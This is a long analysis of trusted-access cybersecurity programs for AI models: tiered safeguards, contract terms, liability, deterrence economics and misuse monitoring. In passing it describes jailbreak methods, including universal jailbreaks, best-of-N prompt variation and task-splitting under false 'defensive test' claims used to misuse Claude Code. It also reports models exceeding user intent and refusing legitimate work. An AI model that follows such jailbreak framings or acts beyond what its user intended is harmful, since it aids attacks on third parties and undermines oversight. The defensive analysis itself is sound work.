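OpenAI said in May that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive and wasn't meant to add much capability. If that had remained true, the higher tier would have given users little that they couldn't get by jailbreaking the ordinary model.

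In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announcement introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as "both more permissive and more capable". On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, it scored 39.5%, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The lead was smaller on CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws (85.6% against 81.8%), and on SEC-bench Pro, where they look for flaws in complex software (69.8% against 63.1%). Some of the gain could come from fewer refusals, because a model scores nothing on the parts of a test it refuses. The announcement doesn't separate this effect from greater capability.

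The results for GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, are more mixed. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. But on ExploitBench, a harder test that leaves more of the target's defences switched on, Sol with Blue access did better when both models had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. Sol's refusals can't have been much of a handicap on that test, since it still came out ahead.

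OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to break out of one of the browser's protective layers. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. This is good evidence that the model can do serious security work, but showing how much its special training contributed would require running the same search with Sol. Under its own risk framework, OpenAI rated both models High for cybersecurity, below the top category, Critical.

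GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. In its announcement, OpenAI called the model "a major leap in security research" and said it had trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, meaning the systems and actions that a test covers. This training could stop an automated test from reaching a neighbouring company's server, but it can't detect when a user sets a false scope at the start.

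So the original description applies only to the May preview. The higher tier now offers extra skill on some tasks, so a stolen account or a bad approval can do more harm. OpenAI seems to recognize this, because it requires a company with Daybreak Red to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

### Why approval doesn't switch anything on

Relaxed safeguards stay off by default after OpenAI approves access. An administrator must first enable them for chosen people or projects. In the current version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then turn on a switch before making a request. In versions without this switch, some older models behave as they did before. Through the API, a request can include the choice of safeguards. For GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide says that requests without this setting get standard safeguards.

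Approval does not loosen safeguards across a company's whole account, probably because companies use one account for many purposes. A software firm might run its security tests and its public chatbot through the same OpenAI organization. If approval applied to everything, members of the public using the chatbot would get the security team's permissions. OpenAI tells such firms to enable Daybreak only in projects they use internally.

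Anthropic takes a similar approach on its developer platform, where an administrator assigns access to a particular workspace and can't choose the default one. Its higher tiers also have limits of 75 and 25 users, and if an organization exceeds its limit, every workspace loses access until the number of users comes down. On Anthropic's Team plan, however, access turns on automatically for every user, including any who never do security work.

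A switch also limits the harm a model can do by mistake. OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards increase the risk from both deliberate misuse and misalignment, where a model acts in ways its user didn't intend. In coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in an isolated environment and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them.

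#### The newest models in the Blue tier

A Blue user's switch has no effect on some of the newest models.

| Models | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
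| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, and that access through Blue would follow. It had strengthened its safeguards after OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The GPT-5.6 card had described a policy of starting conservatively and easing restrictions after seeing how people use a model. Holding back the newest models fits that policy, since OpenAI has had the least time to learn where their classifiers fail.

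By December, Blue users had relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only if their organization also had Red approval. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, so they must choose between Astra, the newest model, with ordinary safeguards and an older model that refuses less. Attackers without approval face the same safeguards on Astra, so the researchers aren't behind them on that model. But the researchers lose the advantage that trusted access was supposed to give them.

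### What no tier unlocks

In every tier of the CVP, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, large-scale destruction of data or devices, election interference, causing physical damage, and asking for help while openly stating a harmful purpose. Anthropic describes the list as partial. Some of these activities, such as extortion, could never be part of an honest security test, but others could. A company might flood its own website with requests to find out how much traffic it can survive, for example, but the ban on denial-of-service attacks has no stated exception for owners. The ban on openly stated harmful purposes will not catch people who keep their purpose to themselves. Approval also leaves Anthropic's safeguards in other fields unchanged, so a security researcher in the top tier gets no extra help with biology.

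OpenAI's list from May was more technical. It said safeguards for users with trusted access would still block credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a hidden way back into a system), malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The boundary has been less strict in practice. By August, OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber's program for decrypting browser cookies as a successful answer to a Red user. Cookies can give whoever holds them access to someone's accounts, so the program could be used for credential theft. OpenAI may consider the program acceptable in an authorized test, but then the user's permission matters more than the technique, and the model cannot independently verify that permission.

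A prohibition in the rules also needs a working block behind it, as Helton's anecdote from April about getting ransomware after approval suggests.

### Refusals that remain and blocks that fail

Refusals still frustrate legitimate users after they are approved. Anthropic warns CVP members to expect some refusals of permitted work but doesn't say how often they occur. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI said researchers had complained of persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, its permissive model at the time.

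The GPT-5.6 system card has more figures, but they cover missed misuse better than false blocks. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users, and it let them retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. A tenfold rise in blocks could mean much better detection, or a much lower threshold that also catches many honest requests. The card's refusal tests don't resolve this. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusal in 98.9% of harmless cases, but the cybersecurity results include no equivalent score. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra refused harmless requests less often than Sol did, but that comparison wasn't limited to cybersecurity.

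The card reports that the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set, compared with 94.8% in biology. But OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker must get past the safeguards repeatedly. If each step had an independent 80% chance of being caught, only about three attacks in 10,000 would get through five steps undetected.

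Those chances aren't independent, however, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many prohibited requests, can reuse it at every step. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak initially let the model solve 10% of the tasks on CyberGym with the safeguards running, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

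The institute's testers could read the safety reasoner's thinking and see the classifiers' decisions in real time, which an ordinary attacker can't do. Even so, the result weakens any assumption that a fixed prohibition will hold just because it applies to everyone. The card has no separate results for approved users, who face fewer blocks to begin with, so it is unclear whether the remaining prohibitions are as hard for them to get past as for the public.

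### Tying answers to credentials

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed a more systematic version of these schemes before most of them existed. Developers, with help from experts, would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what credential a user needs for each. In an example from biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes an answer, the system would identify the answer's category and check the user's credentials. It could then let the answer through, refuse and name the missing credential, or, in doubtful cases, record more and review the answer before deciding.

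Wybitul wanted to reduce two kinds of error, one of which is refusing honest users. If a developer asks for credentials only where it would have refused anyway, honest users lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, which is true for honest users. But the old refusal also stopped attackers, and any who obtain the credential will now get through. Wybitul proposes making the checks strict enough to deter nearly all attackers.

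The other error is answering a dangerous request that a user has split into harmless-looking questions, which can happen when a classifier judges each question alone. Wybitul would refuse such questions by default and require credentials for them. Honest users would then need credentials for answers that used to require none. Wybitul estimated that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure may not hold for computer security, where people routinely ask models to read, test and repair code.

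Wybitul considers three ways to build the system, including separate models for different users and classifiers outside the model. Separate models would be robust, because a model can't reveal knowledge it never had, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of them. Classifiers are the most practical option, but they are often less capable than the model they monitor, because a slow check would delay every answer. Attackers can exploit this difference in capability.

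The third design stores knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own small module within a single model. The developer would first remove that knowledge from the model, then train a new version in which training material on each restricted subject changes only the matching module. When a question activates a module, the system would check the user's credentials. Attackers who stopped the module from activating would avoid the check, but the model would then lack the knowledge they wanted. Wybitul describes this design as entirely theoretical and had not tested it.

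OpenAI's screening most closely resembles the classifier option, because it sorts content into categories and treats some of them differently for vetted users. Its cyber models resemble Wybitul's separate models but lack their main protection, because the ordinary model keeps much of its knowledge of attacks and is only more likely to refuse to use it. An outsider who gets past those refusals can still get help, as the UK institute's testers did.

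The proposal also assumes that dangerous knowledge divides neatly into parts, that suitable credentials exist and that classifiers rarely misjudge a category. Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may depend entirely on knowledge that honest work also needs. Certificates may be unavailable in some countries, so Wybitul suggests approving researchers there manually. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

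Security poses a further difficulty because a credential attached only to the user cannot show what that person is currently authorized to test. A biosafety certificate is lasting evidence of how a person can handle dangerous material, but a penetration tester's permission covers particular systems for a particular period. In June, OpenAI said it would work with customers to give its safeguards identifiers for the specific systems those customers operate or protect. If the identifiers are reliable, a classifier could compare the target of an attack with a list of what the customer may test. This would supply the fact missing from the React request.

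## What users agree to, and when penalties deter misuse

Classifiers can't yet compare a target with a list of systems the user may test, so developers depend on what users promise about their targets. Users make these promises in a contract, so if they break one, the developer has a legal claim against a known person or company. How much this deters misuse depends on what the user has to lose.

### What users promise

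The most detailed public terms are in an addendum that OpenAI asked businesses to accept when they applied for Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI was using the addendum in August 2026 and may have since revised it for Daybreak.

A business that signs the agreement promises that its application is "true and correct in all respects" and that it will report any material change. A false answer, or a failure to update an answer, is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the agreement. The employee who fills in the form attests only that the answers are correct to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. The business's promise has no such qualification, so an honest mistake by the employee could still put the business in breach.

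The business also agrees to use the access only for legitimate, defensive and authorized work by its own staff. OpenAI further bars government users from offensive operations, including some hacking that an intelligence agency could lawfully do.

Anthropic has tied permission to the uses each applicant described. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), its September email to a successful applicant, limited the relaxed safeguards to those uses. Anthropic could revoke or narrow the permission if the applicant did anything else. A bug hunter who had described testing websites and then began taking ransomware apart might have broken these terms, even though Anthropic readily approves that work for other people. When Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October, it let earlier members keep their existing terms for the models they already used.

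OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which OpenAI has worded in two ways, covers what users agree not to do. The addendum lists techniques, including exploitation, credential theft, evasion and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on a network). Penetration testers use many of these techniques in their work, so OpenAI adds an exception for authorized testing, malware analysis and other benign work. The exception doesn't apply if the work enables real-world harm or gives "actionable assistance for abuse". This is hard to judge in advance when a researcher publishes an exploit that anyone can use.

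On its Daybreak help page, OpenAI instead bans compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. The ban includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or "in excess of granted authorization". This is the better rule, because permission separates a test from a break-in. It also covers a common mistake in honest tests. Suppose a shop hires someone to test its website, and the tester finds a password there and uses it to enter the payment company's servers. The tester has exceeded the authorization without meaning any harm.

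### Inspection, reporting and payment

Applicants to the CVP accept its terms in Anthropic's application portal. Münch writes in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* that membership carries security, confidentiality and responsible-use requirements. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company shows customers any extra terms for such programmes before they join. It doesn't appear to publish the CVP's, so outsiders can't tell whether the programme has its own rules on audits, indemnities, liability caps or incident reports. The nearest public guide is Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its general contract for business customers.

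| Subject | OpenAI's trusted-access addendum | Anthropic's general business terms |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No named audit right, but OpenAI can demand documents or assurances | No named audit right, but the customer must answer reasonable questions about its identity and use |
| Reporting | The customer must immediately report suspected unauthorized access, or any use outside the approved purposes | The customer must promptly report a compromised account |
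| Indemnity | The customer covers what OpenAI owes to third parties because of use that breaks the addendum | The customer covers third-party claims over its inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's policies |
| Cap on what the customer owes | None | Fees from the past 12 months, except for indemnities |

An audit right would let the developer inspect the customer's own records. The developer may already have the prompts and outputs, so an audit could mainly add proof of permission, such as a letter from the target's owner. OpenAI can get much the same result by making continued access depend on seeing the letter, but that puts no pressure on a customer who has finished an attack and doesn't plan to return.

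OpenAI's addendum appears to impose a broader reporting duty than Anthropic's general terms. Under the addendum, a testing firm must tell OpenAI if it discovers that one of its own employees has used the model to attack a stranger. Anthropic's general terms mention only a compromised account, which wouldn't obviously cover misuse by an employee with a valid login. The CVP's own terms may cover this case.

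An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The one customers give OpenAI has no upper limit, so a small firm that spends a few thousand dollars a year on the model could owe millions. Anthropic caps ordinary damages but not indemnities, so its customers face a similar risk if a victim sues Anthropic. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to an indemnity.

Anthropic's consumer terms make individuals with a Pro or Max plan responsible for everything that happens on their account and require them to report unauthorized access immediately. They must also indemnify the company for breaches, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. In practice, Anthropic could recover no more than the person owns.

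### Who can impose a penalty

The developer can impose only some of the penalties a user might face.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access, suspension or removal | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | A belief that the user broke the rules |
| Payment to the developer | An arbitrator or court, on the developer's claim | Proof of a breach and a loss, or a third-party claim covered by the indemnity |
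| Damages to the victim | A civil court, on the victim's claim | An identified defendant, and proof of fault and harm |
| Fine or prison | A criminal court, after a public prosecutor brings charges | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Removing a customer's access is the quickest penalty. OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary to protect its services and doesn't have to refund the customer. Anthropic normally gives 30 days' notice before ending a business contract over a breach, but it can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has violated its policies.

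If customers who use Claude through Google's cloud commit severe or repeated abuse, Google can also suspend or end their access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services generally. Losing all Google Cloud services could be a much heavier penalty than losing a security model for a company that keeps its website and records there.

Criminal penalties depend mostly on what the user does with the model's answer. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access and also lets victims sue. Breaking a developer's terms probably isn't a crime under the Act by itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. By the same logic, an approved user who obtains a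 forbidden exploit has broken a contract, and commits the hacking offence by trying to use it on someone's system. Applying for access with another person's passport may itself be a different crime.

The contract can also forbid conduct that prosecutors would not charge. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A researcher who tests a system without permission to warn its owner could therefore lose trusted access without facing charges.

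As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of OpenAI or Anthropic penalizing a trusted-access user for a breach, or of such a user being prosecuted. Helton's ransomware experiment went beyond the approval but wasn't an attack. The lack of cases could mean that breaches are rare, that the developers seldom detect them, or that the developers close accounts without announcing it. This lack probably weakens deterrence, because people judge their chance of getting caught partly from the cases they hear about.

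### What a contract can't do for the victim

If an employee of an approved testing firm uses the model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital loses $10 million, the hospital can sue the firm under ordinary law. But it generally can't enforce the firm's promise to OpenAI to test only authorized systems, because the hospital didn't sign that agreement.

The parties to a contract can write in enforceable rights for outsiders. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires resellers to give Google such rights in their contracts with customers. OpenAI's addendum gives no such rights to the people its users might attack.

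An indemnity helps the hospital only indirectly, by requiring the firm to reimburse OpenAI for what OpenAI owes the hospital. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay the whole $10 million and the firm had only $3 million, OpenAI would bear the other $7 million. If the court found that OpenAI owed nothing, the hospital would have to seek the money from the firm and would probably recover $3 million at most. Neither outcome would give patients the treatment they missed. The indemnity prevents harm only if the prospect of paying makes the firm supervise its staff beforehand.

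Some contract terms can leave outsiders worse off. The early terms of Project Glasswing restricted what partners could share about the threats they found. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). In May, Anthropic changed its position to let partners warn others who might have similar flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Some secrecy may be justified because publishing an unpatched flaw also informs attackers, but a rule that protects the partner can leave a small company unaware that it has the same flaw.

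### Whether a developer can contract out of its duty of care

A developer and its business customer can mostly agree in advance how to divide their losses. Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe are under California law, which sets some limits. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids terms that excuse a party from its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law, and California courts generally won't enforce a release from gross negligence. They also look for clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence. The indemnity in Anthropic's contracts excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of contract, but it doesn't mention ordinary negligence.

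The user's agreement with the developer does not bind the hospital, which never agreed to it. To hold the developer liable, the hospital would still have to prove that the developer owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. That is difficult when somebody else deliberately committed the crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that people generally have no duty to protect others from a third party unless they helped create the danger or have a special relationship with someone involved.

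A developer that relaxed its safeguards for the attacker would find it harder to argue that it only failed to step in. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably enables someone else's misconduct. A related doctrine, negligent entrustment, applies to people who give something dangerous to someone they have reason to distrust, for example by handing car keys to a drunk driver. A careful vetting review is evidence of reasonable care, but if the developer approved a user after a reviewer noted a suspicious document, the note is evidence that the developer had reason to distrust that user.

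OpenAI admits on its current application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A victim's lawyer could quote this to show that misuse was foreseeable, but it wouldn't prove that OpenAI was careless, since no reasonable check could stop every criminal.

Many American victims would face two more obstacles. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars suits under the Act for negligent software design, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. Much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost income. A patient physically harmed by the hospital's shutdown might therefore have a better claim than a shop whose website went down for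 a week.

Lawmakers have begun to limit the ways AI companies can avoid liability. Since January 2026, companies that develop or use AI can't defend themselves in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still blame a human attacker. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It stops producers from excluding their liability by contract, or reducing it because a third party contributed to the damage. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. They must also show that the product was defective, which may be hard if the model did what its developer meant it to do for approved users.

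*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concluded that developers who don't take adequate precautions face a significant risk of liability, but that it is quite uncertain how U.S. courts would apply existing law. A developer therefore can't rely on its customer contracts to protect it from victims' claims, though victims can't be sure that a court would award them compensation.

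### When a penalty deters

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated offenders as people who weigh what they would gain against what they expect to lose. A simple version for trusted access uses five quantities. G is what the user gains from misuse, p is the chance that somebody detects it, and q is the chance of punishment after detection. S is the size of the penalty and W is everything the user can lose. The user refrains if:

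G < p × q × min(S, W)

The last term is the smaller of S and W. A court can order a person with $2,000 to pay $5 million, but that person loses only $2,000.

In the invented example below, misuse brings in $200,000 and the total penalty is $5 million. Misuse is detected 30% of the time and punished in half of those cases, so the expected loss is 15% of whatever the user can lose.

| | Established testing firm | Employee of that firm | Criminal with a stolen identity |
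|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from misuse (G) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of punishment (p × q) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| What the user can lose (W) | $3 million | $1 million | $2,000 |
| Expected loss | $450,000 | $150,000 | $300 |
| Deterred? | Yes | No | No |

The firm can lose its assets, its clients and its reputation, so misuse loses money on average as long as the overall chance of punishment stays above about 7%. If that chance fell to 2%, the expected loss would be $60,000 and misuse would be profitable. Even then, most firms wouldn't attack a hospital, because their owners don't want to hurt people, so this calculation mainly applies to the few that would consider it.

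The criminal can lose only the money spent on false documents and the account. Even if detection and punishment were certain, the criminal would lose $2,000 and gain $200,000. Raising the penalty from $5 million to $50 million would make no difference to the criminal or the firm, because both would already lose everything they have at $5 million.

People with no money to lose can still be sent to prison. Suppose the criminal would count a prison sentence as a loss of $1 million. If they use a stolen identity, perhaps one detected case in 200 leads the police to the right person. With detection still at 30%, the threat of prison adds only $1,500 to the expected loss. Identity checks mainly raise that figure. A criminal who had to apply under their own name would face a much greater chance of arrest, and might not apply at all. An attacker working for a hostile government may have little to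 fear even under their own name, because that government won't hand them over.

Misuse can be worth the risk to an employee even when it isn't to the firm, because the $3 million at stake is the firm's. This is the best argument for holding the firm responsible, since it has a reason to limit who gets access and to monitor how they use it, and it knows its staff far better than the developer does.

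#### People who can't pay

Economists call a person who can't pay full damages judgment-proof. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that such people have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to do risky things, because they don't have to pay for losses beyond their assets. They also have too little reason to buy insurance, since part of what they bought would cover losses they would never have to pay for themselves.

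The result applies directly to OpenAI's unlimited liability. Removing the cap increases the threat to a large bank, but for a firm with three testers and $100,000 in assets, any claim above $100,000 has the same effect. The developer could raise what small users stand to lose by requiring a deposit or insurance. In later work on minimum assets and compulsory insurance, Shavell warned that such requirements can shut out people whose work is worth more than the risk it creates. Here those people would include many volunteers and bug hunters. Insurance would do little to deter deliberate crime, because insurers generally don't cover harm that the policyholder causes on purpose, though a policy might cover a firm for an employee it hadn't known was dishonest.

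Losing access is part of S, and the size of that loss changes over time. A testing firm that can't compete without a restricted model has a lot to lose. If an openly available model becomes almost as good, losing access matters little to the firm. But the extra gain from misusing the restricted model also shrinks, so the weaker penalty is less of a concern.

#### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, as long as the user can pay, but real offenders don't seem to respond equally to both. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, found much better evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than that they respond to longer sentences. The review found good evidence for the chance of apprehension, which corresponds to p, but much less for the chance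 of punishment afterwards, which corresponds to q.

This research is mostly about police patrols and prison sentences, so it may not apply to companies that could lose a software account. A company with lawyers probably reads its contract more closely than offenders read sentencing guidelines. Still, the evidence suggests that developers would deter more misuse by improving detection than by adding harsher penalties to their contracts.

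Detection also depends partly on users reporting themselves, which the addendum may discourage. Suppose the testing firm discovers what its employee has done. If it keeps quiet, its expected loss is $450,000. If it reports the misuse as required, OpenAI can suspend it without a refund and pursue it for unlimited damages, and OpenAI doesn't promise leniency for honesty. If the firm expects reporting to cost it $1 million, it has a financial reason to hide the attack.

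Louis Kaplow and Shavell proposed a remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). People who report themselves pay slightly less than the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent. In this example, charging them $440,000 would make reporting worthwhile and misuse hardly more attractive than before. A developer could offer something similar by promising to keep a firm in the scheme if it reports a rogue employee within a day. The victim would also find out sooner.

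### Who should bear responsibility

One view is that the person who chooses the target should be responsible for the attack. That person knows whether the target's owner agreed to it, which the developer usually doesn't know. The attacker also makes the final decision to cause harm, which is why people blame a burglar and not the shop that sold the crowbar. If developers had to pay for every crime by an approved user, they would probably approve fewer users. They would be especially wary of small firms, whose indemnities are worth little, so honest defenders would lose access.

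The reply is that the party to blame for harm may not be the one best placed to prevent it. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that the law should often place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A developer can apply one improved check to thousands of accounts and notice that five supposedly unrelated applicants are asking about the same hospital. The hospital can't see that pattern. The developer also earns money from the access, so it has a reason to approve too many people if it never pays for the harm. Helton compares AI developers with banks, which can be held liable for what malicious customers do.

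However, judging whether a party can prevent misuse cheaply must take into account the honest work that prevention stops. A developer can avoid nearly all liability by refusing every request for an exploit, which would barely hurt the developer but would greatly hinder defenders. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) gives a more useful test for when to make one party police another. The penalties on the wrongdoer must be inadequate, the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to act, and it must be able to detect misconduct reliably at a reasonable cost. Misuse under a stolen identity clearly meets the first condition. The third is doubtful for a single exploit request, but more plausible for a forged document or an account that suddenly changes hands.

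There is a case for dividing responsibility according to what each party can know. Users should answer for the targets they choose, and firms for the staff they give access to. Developers should answer for careless vetting and for ignoring warnings, but not for every crime that follows a reasonable approval. This is close to an ordinary negligence standard. It would be hard to apply because a court would have to decide what careful vetting looks like in a field less than a year old, and developers hold most of the evidence.

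The developer could be judgment-proof too, since an attack on a power grid or a payment network might cause more damage than any AI company could pay for. Even full liability would then give the developer too little reason to take care. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when they can still afford the damages. Courts would need to estimate how close each case came to disaster, and they have little experience doing that for AI.

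## How misuse by approved users is logged and detected

A penalty deters only users who think they might get caught. Catching misuse by approved users depends mostly on logs of their prompts and the model's answers, because the developer has relaxed the safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the misuse.

### From a stored prompt to a closed account

The developer stores approved users' prompts and outputs. Automated systems flag signs of misuse in them, both within single conversations and across sessions and accounts. Someone then reviews the flags, and if the misuse is real, the developer narrows or withdraws the user's access.

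Suppose an employee of an approved testing firm asks on Monday for an exploit for a particular mail server, and on Wednesday for a way to get files past its antivirus software. A red team might need both. The following week, the employee asks for help wording a message that demands payment for the return of some files. A developer that kept all three requests could recognize a likely extortion attempt. If it had deleted the first two, it would have only the message, which could be meant for a training exercise.

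People can't read every conversation, so software has to choose which ones they look at. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a way to do this at Anthropic. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to record whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little computing power because Claude has already processed the conversation.

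On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. Perhaps stronger evidence is that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. It also has a weakness that seems hard to avoid. If a user gets the model to help with an attack by falsely claiming it is authorized, the model then assesses a conversation that contains the same false claim.

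### Why one request is not enough

Anthropic's help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons for looking beyond single requests. The first is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through. A filter that checks each prompt separately does not take the earlier attempts into account. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the technique in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), got harmful answers from GPT-4o to 89% of their test requests by trying up to 10,000 variations of each.

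However, a developer may not need the prompts to catch this. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and 299 blocked requests from one account in an hour would look odd even without the text. Approved users also have less need for the technique, since they already have permission for much of what other people try to extract.

Anthropic's other reason for keeping the text, long campaigns, is a better one. In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspected state-sponsored attackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attempt intrusions at roughly 30 organizations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own. According to Anthropic's report that November, the attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was helping with defensive tests. An approved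 tester could truthfully give the same explanation.

Anthropic spent ten days from its first suspicion working out the extent of that operation, and banned accounts as it found them. The attackers had longer than ten days to do harm, because their attacks began before Anthropic suspected them. More recent campaigns have been larger. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites Anthropic's September 2026 threat report on a campaign that targeted about 50 organizations. In that campaign, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

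Someone who steals a customer's login can also misuse the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests look ordinary one at a time, so a developer can spot them only by comparing them with the account's usual activity. Suppose a hospital's programmers normally use the model during the day to tidy up billing software. If their account starts examining a foreign company's servers at three in the morning, the change is more suspicious than any single request.

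OpenAI similarly argues for looking at related requests together. Its example, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, is several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers who use its Mythos-class models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. This was a change only for organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept the conversations of consumers and most other customers. By late November, the rule covered versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers can use these models without retention only if Anthropic expressly authorizes it.

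The rule depends on the model, not the user's status, so it also covers Fable users who have never applied for trusted access. Companies can turn on retention in one workspace, perhaps the security team's, and keep ZDR in the others. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags one, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Some organizations can also encrypt the data with their own keys and get a record of who has accessed it.

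These limits on curious employees are sensible, but the exception for flagged material is wider than it looks. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. Anthropic describes flags as rare, which may be true of customers overall, but a red team routinely does the kind of work that classifiers are supposed to flag. Its most sensitive conversations, such as those about unfixed flaws in its employer's systems, may therefore be the most likely to be kept.

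Anthropic says it needs to keep data for a "meaningful period of time", but, as Help Net Security pointed out, it doesn't argue that this has to be 30 days. With 30-day retention, an attacker who took one step every five weeks would never have two unflagged steps in storage at once. But the target's owner may repair the flaw during such a slow attack, and any flagged step could stay on record for much longer.

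### Why approved users are harder to monitor

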